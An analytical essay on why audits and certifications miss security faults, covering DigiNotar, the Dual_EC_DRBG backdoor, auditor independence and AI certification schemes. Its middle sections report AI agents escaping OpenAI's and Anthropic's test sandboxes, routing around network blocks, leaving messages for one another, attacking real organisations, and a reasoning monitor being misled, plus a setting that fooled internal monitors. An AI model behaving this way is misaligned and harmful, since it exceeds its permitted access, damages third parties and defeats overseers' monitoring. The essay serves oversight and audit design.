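An intruder entered DigiNotar's network in June 2011 and created at least 531 false certificates in July. The company noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but didn't tell the public. It missed one for Google, which someone used in August to intercept traffic between Google and about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The public learned of it at the end of August, after a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google forum why the Chrome browser was showing a warning. Chrome showed the warning because DigiNotar wasn't on its built-in list of the issuers Google used. Browser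 makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

DigiNotar had passed audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers under a European standard for certificate issuers. Such audits mainly check whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the break-in for DigiNotar, found outdated software on the public web servers and no antivirus protection on the servers it examined. The machines that signed certificates were in a physically secure room, but an intruder could reach them over the office network, and one stolen password gave access to all of them.

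A penetration test that started at DigiNotar's public website and aimed for its signing machines would probably have found these faults. The auditors may have done their own task properly, but a customer who heard that DigiNotar had "passed an audit" could easily have assumed that somebody had tried to break in. Auditors' incentives are a separate problem, since even a completely independent auditor who examined only procedures would have missed the faults.

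The case also led to a check that doesn't depend on issuers. Under Certificate Transparency, a system Google's engineers proposed after the breach, issuers record their certificates in public logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't request. Chrome has required new certificates to appear in such logs since 2018.

### A weakness written into a standard

Encryption depends on random numbers that attackers cannot predict. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four methods for generating them. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that protects government communications and intercepts foreign ones.

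The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together. Adding *P* to itself *s* times gives *sP*. Computing *sP* is easy, but working out *s* from *P* and *sP* is practically impossible for a well-chosen curve. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. In each round it computes its output from *sQ* and its next secret number from *sP*.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Then:

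> *sP* = *s*(*dQ*) = *d*(*sQ*)

An outsider who sees the output can recover *sQ* with a little guessing, because the generator leaves out only a few bits. Someone who knows *d* can multiply *sQ* by it to get *sP*, which gives the next secret number and therefore all later output. The output looks almost perfectly random to everyone else, so statistical tests can't reveal whether anyone knows *d*.

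Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. They didn't claim that anyone had kept such a number, and nobody has publicly proved it since. But NIST had not shown how the NSA chose the points. In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that pointed to a deliberate back door. NIST then advised against using the method and later removed it from the standard.

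Product testing could not have caught the problem, because testers check whether a product follows the standard. The standard let developers generate their own points, which was safer, but a product had to use the published ones to qualify for US government validation. The validation tests also missed an ordinary bug that stopped OpenSSL's validated version of the generator from working in real use, which the OpenSSL project disclosed in December 2013.

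The right check was to demand an explanation of how the generator's points were chosen. A designer can compute such points from a public starting value by a fixed procedure, which anyone can repeat to confirm that nobody chose them to fit a secret. Outsiders noticed the missing explanation within about a year by reading the standard, but NIST took another six years to act. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Outside researchers established that in 2012 someone had replaced the *Q* in Juniper's version of the generator with another point, which would have let whoever chose it decrypt customers' traffic.

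### Test environments that did not hold AI agents

AI developers measure how well their models can carry out cyberattacks by telling a model to break into a target in a sandbox. They switch off safeguards that customers' versions have, since these would hide what the model can do. The sandbox is then almost the only thing containing a capable attacker. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their sandboxes had failed to contain models during testing.

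OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox, which had no internet access, through Artifactory, the package store, which did. OpenAI had designed the environment so that agents would download software from Artifactory and never contact public sites directly. On 9 July, the network controls correctly blocked an agent's direct attempt to go online, but the agent then got Artifactory to send its requests.

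OpenAI's technical report records a series of warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face:

- On 8 May, an agent with a task it couldn't complete tried to get online through Artifactory and failed.
- By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. Around the same time, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and agents leaving messages for one another.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
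- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken full control of Artifactory. They took it offline, repaired the faults they knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different fault.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI learned of its own role only after an alert on 19 July about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Those attacks had not contributed to the break-in. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed the match.

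An auditor following the advice to examine whatever connects the sandbox to everything else would have tried to make Artifactory fetch an outside page. The agents had in effect already run this test by 26 May, almost eight weeks before the alert that led to the investigation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the messages or understand what they meant. The tools had raised alarms, so a test of the monitoring software alone would have missed this weakness. A drill that also tested how people handled an alert, up to the point of making a decision, might have found it.

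Routine checks were also missing. On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights on a machine through a publicly known fault in its Linux kernel, which a check for missing patches should have caught. OpenAI now recommends that organisations have AI agents continuously attack their own security limits, because the systems change too quickly for a single check to stay valid.

Anthropic's failure was simpler. The instructions for its cybersecurity tests told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the test environments. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching 141,006 runs of these tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which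 Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

In the most serious incident, a real company's web address used the fictional target's name, and Claude obtained several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

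One attempt to open a connection from inside the environment before the test began would have revealed the mistake. Anthropic lists this kind of check first among the measures that could have helped. It also had stored transcripts of the incidents and found all three within two days of starting to look.

The first search covered only runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access, and it missed others that turned out to have it. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The original mistake was a wrong belief about which environments had internet access, so a search that relied on similar beliefs was likely to miss something.

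Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it found was part of a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. In the malicious package case, the model usually went ahead even when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. Better judgement by the model might have limited the harm, but the open connection was still a fault in the environment.

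These environments weren't products, and the models in them had instructions to attack, so the incidents are weak evidence about how Codex or Claude Code behaves on a programmer's computer. Anthropic did test some of its product safeguards against the first three incidents. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning missed the malicious package because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of its actions can repeat the agent's mistakes.

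The European Commission has not yet ruled on the conduct of OpenAI or Anthropic. It was already in talks with both companies in July, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). Since 2 August it has had powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of the most powerful models. In September it received a report of another incident, described in *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (The Star, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. The first such requests cover, among other topics, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

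As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open in December or January and that fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents during testing.

### Types of failure

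The six cases fall into five types, and each type calls for a different check.

| Case | Type of failure | Reason for confidence beforehand | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | A privileged tool added attack surface | Common Criteria certificate | Outside researcher |
| CrowdStrike | An update escaped testing | Stress test, validator, Windows certification of the sensor | Customers whose computers crashed |
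| DigiNotar | An audit covered the wrong thing | Audits under a European standard | A user in Iran |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | A standard hid a weakness | NIST's approval | Two outside researchers |
| OpenAI's test environment | A privileged tool added attack surface | Repairs after the July outage | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's test environments | A setting was wrong | Belief that the environment was offline | Anthropic |

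Some cases fit more than one type. CrowdStrike's sensor was also a privileged tool, which is why one bad file could crash a whole computer. OpenAI's case involved a privileged service, but people also saw warnings and let the tests continue, which no inspection of the software would have revealed.

The certificates and audits in the table were genuine, but none of them covered the part that failed. An audit report is therefore most useful when the reader can match it to a specific claim. For anything the report leaves out, the reader has to look for other evidence or assume that nobody has checked it.

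### Why famous cases give no failure rate

These cases are known because something went badly wrong and somebody published the details. Tools that worked for years left no comparable record, and neither did failures that nobody noticed. The six cases therefore don't establish that most security tools fail or that audits are usually worthless. Calculating a failure rate would require counting all the tools in use.

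The numbers in these cases can look like failure rates, but they aren't. CrowdStrike's update affected less than 1% of Windows machines, but that mostly reflects how many of them ran its software. Microsoft called such incidents infrequent, which is plausible, but gave no count. Anthropic first reported six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That figure combines how often the environment was open with how often Claude attacked something real once it was. A user judging the sandbox's reliability needs only the first rate.

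The sample also gives a distorted picture of who finds faults. Outsiders exposed most of these faults, but researchers usually publish what they find, while a developer that discovers its own mistake can fix it quietly, as Anthropic did with the wildcard fault in sandbox-runtime. Companies that investigate themselves and publish the results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did here, can look worse than companies that never investigated.

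## Conflicts of interest and the independence of auditors

A developer that investigates its own failures and publishes them gives users information that a silent developer keeps to itself. Users still have to decide how far to believe a developer that reports its own tool works. The case for caution has three premises:

1. The developer gains when users trust the tool.
2. The developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish.
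3. Users can't see most of the tool's failures for themselves.

A developer's favourable report therefore deserves less weight than the same report from someone without these interests. Even a developer that publishes only true statements could leave users with too good an impression of its tool.

Bayes' rule can show how much to discount an auditor's clean report. Suppose a sound tool always gets a clean report, and a faulty one gets a clean report with probability *q*. A clean report then multiplies the odds that the tool is sound by 1/*q*. The odds double if *q* is 0.5 and stay the same if *q* is 1, because the tool would then have received a clean report whether or not it was sound.

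A developer that chooses which test results to publish raises the chance that a faulty tool gets a clean report. Suppose it commissions three independent tests, each with a 50% chance of missing a fault, and publishes only the most favourable result. If the tool is faulty, the chance that at least one test misses the fault is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Assuming a sound tool always passes, a clean report then multiplies the odds that the tool is sound by only 1.14, even though the published report is accurate and the test is as good as it would have been on its own. The developer could avoid this problem by announcing every test before it starts.

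### What developers can say in reply

Developers know their own systems best. Anthropic could measure auto mode on 52 real cases of Claude going too far because the cases came from its own employees' sessions, which outsiders can't see. But developers can still miss flaws that an outsider with access finds. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one METR evaluator spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The evaluator found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors would probably miss it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, knowledge that Anthropic's own staff had.

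Developers' failures also harm the developers themselves. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Developers' own staff may also depend on the tools. Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said at a conference that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. Developers therefore have good reasons to build tools that work, but these reasons are weaker when nobody notices the failure. The fault that left some Claude Code users' networks open for five weeks probably did Anthropic very little harm, because most of those users never heard about it.

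Developers sometimes publish their own failures. These admissions deserve more trust than good news because they go against the developer's interest, but they can be selective. In May 2026, Anthropic described several risks it had missed when designing its containment systems. The part about Claude Code covers the faults that took effect before the trust prompt but omits both network faults in sandbox-runtime, which were already public. It also reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, which is a measure of convenience rather than containment.

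Users should therefore give less weight to a developer's favorable results about its own tools, but not to its unfavorable ones. Favorable results need little or no discount when anyone can repeat the test, as with an open source sandbox. Developers accept that testing their own tools can bias the results, and OpenAI cites protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason it uses outside assessors.

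### Six questions about independence

An audit is independent if the developer doesn't control it through pay, the choice of scope or a veto on publication. Few audits are completely independent or completely controlled, so it helps to ask about each kind of control separately. The table gives typical answers for four kinds of test.

| Question | In-house | Commissioned | Unpaid academic | Government |
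|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the tester? | Developer | Developer | The researchers themselves | Government |
| Who pays? | Developer | Developer | University or grant | Taxpayers |
| Who sets the scope? | Developer | Developer and tester, by contract | Researchers | Government, within any access agreement |
| What access does the tester get? | Everything | Whatever the contract allows | The public product | The public product, sometimes unreleased models |
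| Who may publish? | Developer | Depends on the contract | Researchers | Government, within any access agreement |
| Who checks the fix? | Developer | Nobody, unless the developer pays for another test | Anyone who reruns the published test | Government, if it tests again |

The tests of auto mode show why a single label, such as "independent", isn't enough. Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs test, in which no prompt injection succeeded, and announced the result itself. But Trajectory Labs hid the attack scenarios from Anthropic, which made the test more independent than one whose scenarios the developer knows in advance.

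Independence doesn't guarantee a good test, either. Ji and colleagues worked without Anthropic's help, but their answer key had flaws. Yang and colleagues found the flaws by rerunning the tasks, but nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the 52 real cases.

Taxpayer funding doesn't remove every conflict of interest. A government tester such as AISI doesn't need the developer's money, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. The government may also want AI companies to invest in its country.

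### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

The best evidence that these arrangements affect what auditors report comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the environmental regulator there.

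Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its emissions in three seasons. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which for most of them was less than proper measurements would have cost, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

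The trial included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of them, 233 according to 3ie, one of the trial's funders, to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, set high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
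- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The new system reduced false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved the most.

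Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from changing who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### How far the trial carries over

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. They cite more direct evidence from Strobl and Xia, who compared two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. This study separates payment from random assignment and spot checks, though it wasn't an experiment.

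Auditors of AI safety tools face a similar, perhaps stronger, temptation, because large developers are so few that losing one client could be serious. But Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, so 29% should not be treated as an estimate of how many AI audits are false. The Gujarat auditors sent their reports to a regulator that barely read them, whereas organisations such as METR publish under their own names and depend on their reputations.

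The plants probably cleaned up because the regulator could fine or close them and was now getting better information. Few developers face a comparable penalty for a leaky sandbox, so if audits became more honest, users might learn more about the tools without the tools improving.

Spot checks should carry over well, at least for sandboxes. Emissions vary from day to day, but a sandbox test should give the same result whenever someone repeats it with the same version and settings. A second tester could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests at little cost. An auditor's judgement about how a developer's staff respond to alerts would be much harder to repeat. Relying on rotation and professional licences also looks risky, since Gujarat already had both while auditors were filing false readings.

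### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft. At Boeing, these employees checked designs for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. According to the 2020 final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't understand the change. Some of the Boeing employees authorized to act on the FAA's behalf also knew that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator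 test, but they didn't tell the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey of these employees in 2016, 39% of respondents had felt possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

An expert committee appointed by the US transport secretary endorsed delegation in January 2020, after both crashes. The FAA can't employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, and manufacturers' engineers know the designs best. Commercial flying also became extremely safe under this system. Boeing is a single case, chosen because it went badly, so it can't show that delegated checks usually fail.

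The Boeing case shows that specialist knowledge inside a company helps a regulator only if it reaches the regulator. In December 2020, Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees, but required the agency to approve each of these representatives and banned manufacturers from interfering with their work. An AI developer's internal safety staff are in a weaker position than Boeing's representatives, because they usually have no formal duty to anyone outside the company.

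### Evaluators inside the developer

Embedded assessment is meant to give evaluators both the access that outsiders usually lack and the independence that employees lack. Outside evaluators work in the developer's offices, and their access to systems, staff and documents is similar to that of the employees who assess the same risks. Charnock and colleagues compare these evaluators to the inspectors the US government stations in slaughterhouses, nuclear plants and the largest banks.

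The METR pilot at Anthropic was the first such assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. Besides the misclassified traffic, METR found a bug that left calls by subagents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than a day. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, rather than the planned two, investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, except an agreed description of the work and its terms.

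Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously, because developers who choose when to invite evaluators may do so when they expect a good result. This has the same effect as publishing only the best of three tests. They also recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. Developers could remove sensitive information from these reports, but not findings that merely make them look bad, and evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. Evaluators would not accept payment that depended on the result.

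Evaluators with a permanent presence at a developer may grow too close to the people they are assessing. Charnock et al. suggest having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings, and requiring a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with the developer. Some US bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to hosting evaluators with ongoing access, OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. Later that month, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of the principles gives developers time to fix problems before assessors publish.

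### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute.

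Korbak said he was told that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models possible to monitor. According to the researchers' open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made employees less willing to disagree openly about safety.

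OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and the two accounts may partly describe the same events. An employee could break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an evaluator. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and outsiders can't tell whether a disclosure went too far without knowing what it contained.

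The dismissals could affect later audits even if OpenAI was justified. Employees who saw a colleague lose a job over contact with METR and don't know exactly what the colleague did wrong have a good reason to tell the next evaluator as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing any secrets by publishing the rule it applied.

### The terms of OpenAI's November pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research organisation, and Goodfire is a company that studies how AI models work internally. The section headings of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include dispute resolution, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so OpenAI has taken up several of the safeguards that Charnock and colleagues discuss.

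Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. OpenAI has to approve each member of the embedded team. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. For six weeks, Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and the agreement forbids it to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so nobody has firmly committed to checking whether OpenAI fixes any problems Transluce finds.

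Transluce will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This helps readers distinguish areas where the evaluators found no problems from areas they weren't allowed to examine. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Under the publication rules quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches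 the team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026).

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

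Approved lists make it clearer to employees whom they can talk to, but they also let the developer know about a conversation before it starts. That will discourage the employees with the most serious concerns from speaking. Some of Boeing's representatives similarly worried about what would happen if they reported undue pressure.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that might one day sell itself to the developer it assesses has a conflict of interest, although the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

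These pilots improve on testing from outside, and no law required OpenAI to accept them. But they will provide little evidence about whether to rely on Codex's sandbox, because they concentrate on OpenAI's models during training and internal use. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to attack a developer's internal sandboxes and permissions, but knew of nobody who had tried this.

### AVERI and the question of who pays

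In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on how outsiders should audit the most advanced AI developers. Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, so that a reader could tell a brief test from a thorough investigation. The lowest level resembles the limited outside testing that was already common. The highest would be reliable enough for countries to use in checking an international agreement on AI.

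AVERI's levels could prevent a repeat of the DigiNotar problem, in which customers knew that a company had passed an audit but not how little the audit covered. However, the levels apply to whole companies, and a developer with excellent general practices can still ship a flawed sandbox.

A scale also doesn't determine who pays auditors. If developers pay them directly, they create the incentive that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. If auditors refuse developers' money, as Transluce does, they depend on donations, which limit how much work they can do. Charnock and colleagues already consider qualified evaluators scarce. Donations can also create conflicts of interest, and AVERI's early supporters included current and former employees of AI companies.

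The Gujarat scheme suggests a third option. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could assign auditors and pay them a fixed fee from it. Random assignment would work less well than in Gujarat, because only a few organisations have the skills to do these audits and some of them already work closely with particular developers. The body could still take the choice of auditor away from the developer and exclude any with a serious conflict of interest.

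### Researchers who sell rival protections

Many of the people who find faults in developers' safety tools have the opposite conflict of interest from the developers, because they gain when users distrust those tools. Pillar Security, AIR and PromptArmor all sell AI security products or services, and consultancies such as NCC Group and Trail of Bits publish work that makes the examinations they sell seem necessary.

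If a researcher with a conflict of interest publishes a working demonstration of a fault, the developer or another researcher can try it, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Cursor and OpenAI checked the faults that Pillar found in their products and fixed them. Readers have to trust a developer much more when it reports finding no faults, because nobody can reproduce a search that the developer describes only in general terms.

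A vendor's interests affect its demonstration of an attack less than they affect its claims about how likely the attack is, how many users it affects, and whether the fault shows that a whole type of protection is inadequate. Readers should be cautious about those claims. For example, Armadin's technical finding about Cowork was correct, but anyone who read only the headline about a "full sandbox escape" would have misunderstood the danger.

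Vendors also have little reason to announce that they looked for flaws and found none, since the developer would get the benefit. The public record therefore contains too few failed attacks by outsiders and too few developer tests that found flaws. Reading both kinds of source helps, but the two biases don't cancel exactly, since neither side publishes how often it looked.

Some organisations have both conflicts. Apollo Research is assessing OpenAI's models, has tested Anthropic's approval classifier, and offers its own monitoring product, Watcher. A developer could withdraw its access after a harsh report, while a mild report could reduce demand for outside monitoring. The two pressures may partly cancel out, but readers can't measure either, so they should give more weight to findings that come with the test cases, the version tested and the number of attempts.

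## Certificates, standards and legal duties

Most customers see only a certificate, not the auditor's full report. A certificate is a short statement that a named body examined a particular thing against a particular standard on a given date. A certificate for how a company manages AI doesn't cover the company's sandbox, and a certificate for the sandbox may not cover next month's version. DigiNotar's customers had the same problem with its audits.

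One way to compare certificates is to ask whether the examination behind each one would have caught a sandbox that left the network open, as Anthropic's sandbox did for 37 days in 2025.

### Reports on a company's processes

SOC 2 is a report by an accounting firm on a company's controls, the procedures it uses to protect customers' data. The company describes its system and controls, and the accountants judge them against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

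A typical software control requires a second engineer to approve every change. The auditor samples the changes and checks that each one was approved. A developer could have a perfect record and still release a broken network filter, because the auditor doesn't check whether the code is correct. The auditor would look at the filter only if the developer had listed it as a control, and even then might just read the developer's test records.

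ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 for managing AI. It requires a company to assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems, act on them and review the results. A certification body checks that the company does this, and its certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly visits. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had a certificate, nine months before it released a sandbox with an open network. Testing the sandbox was not the certifier's job, so the certifier had not necessarily made a mistake.

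A customer will learn more from a SOC 2 report than from a sandbox test about whether a developer's staff can read the customer's code and whether anyone is responsible for handling fault reports.

### Evaluations of one version

Common Criteria is a scheme for evaluating products, and Symantec's antivirus product held a certificate under it. The developer first writes a security target, listing the product version, the threats, the assumptions about where the product runs, and the security functions to evaluate. These nearly match the six parts of a checkable claim. A licensed laboratory tests the product against the target, and a national body issues the certificate. The scheme's seven levels measure how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is.

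If a coding agent's security target included the function "sandboxed commands cannot open outside connections when the allowlist is empty", the laboratory would have to test it. One connection attempt would have exposed the flaw in Anthropic's sandbox. But the laboratory could certify the same product without turning on the sandbox if the target covered only logins and encryption.

Since the developer writes the security target, customers need to read it. Common Criteria partly solves this problem with protection profiles, which are shared lists of requirements for one type of product. A profile for agent sandboxes would stop developers from leaving the network out of the target.

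### AIUC-1, a standard for agents

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). According to Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard, AIUC-1 has more than 50 safeguards, with outside testing every quarter and certification every year.

According to the audit firm Schellman, AIUC first helps the customer fix any gaps, then tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. An auditor then reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British standards body BSI, another auditor, describes its part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

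AIUC's tests address a user's concerns more directly than a review of procedures does, but they could still miss a sandbox that leaves network access open. If the model ignores a planted instruction to send passwords to a stranger, the agent passes even though the sandbox never had to block anything. A buyer should ask whether the testers also tried to connect out from inside the sandbox without relying on the model.

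AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, helps customers prepare and runs the tests, while other schemes keep these roles separate. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and gives no advice. The developer chooses which agent to submit and which of its tools are in scope, so a certificate might cover a version of the agent that can't run shell commands.

A company can hold all of these at once. Fieldguide (2026), which makes audit software, announced an AIUC-1 certificate in addition to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 Type 2 report. Even all three would not include a direct test of a sandbox unless someone had added one to the scope.

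| Scheme | What the examiner looks at | Usual validity | Would it cover the network block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Records of a company's controls | Covers a past period | Only if the company lists it as a control |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | Three years, with yearly visits | No |
| Common Criteria | One version of a product | Usually five years | Yes, if the security target includes it |
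| AIUC-1 | A working agent and the company's policies | One year, with quarterly tests | Perhaps, and often only through the model |

### Version 1 certified, version 40 installed

Suppose a laboratory certifies version 1 of an agent after confirming that its sandbox blocks the network, and a customer installs version 40. If each of the 39 updates had a 1% chance of breaking the block, and nobody repaired a break, the chance that the block still works is 0.99³⁹, or about 68%. With a 5% chance per update, the chance that it still works falls to about 14%.

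Nobody knows the real chance, but the developer could help by publishing which updates changed the relevant code. If only four did, the 14% would rise to 81%. The relevant code has to include the sandbox, the startup code and any tools that run outside the sandbox.

The customer could go back to version 1, but would lose every security fix released since. A certificate can also remain valid after people lose confidence in the product. Symantec's certificate ran until April 2018, almost two years after Ormandy published the faults in the product's engine.

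Real agents change much faster than this example. Claude Code went from version 2.1.88 on 31 March 2026 to at least 2.1.285 by early December, or about 24 version numbers a month. At that rate, roughly 70 versions separate one quarterly test from the next, and a six-month evaluation would certify software that was more than 140 versions old.

Nobody can repeat a full evaluation that often, but a connection test is a small program that can run on every release in minutes. It will detect the faults it was written for if they return, but not a new route to the network that its author didn't consider. Running such tests continuously on the live product also catches changes on the developer's servers, such as a new model behind an approval classifier. Measuring a classifier takes more work, though, because it requires hundreds of cases.

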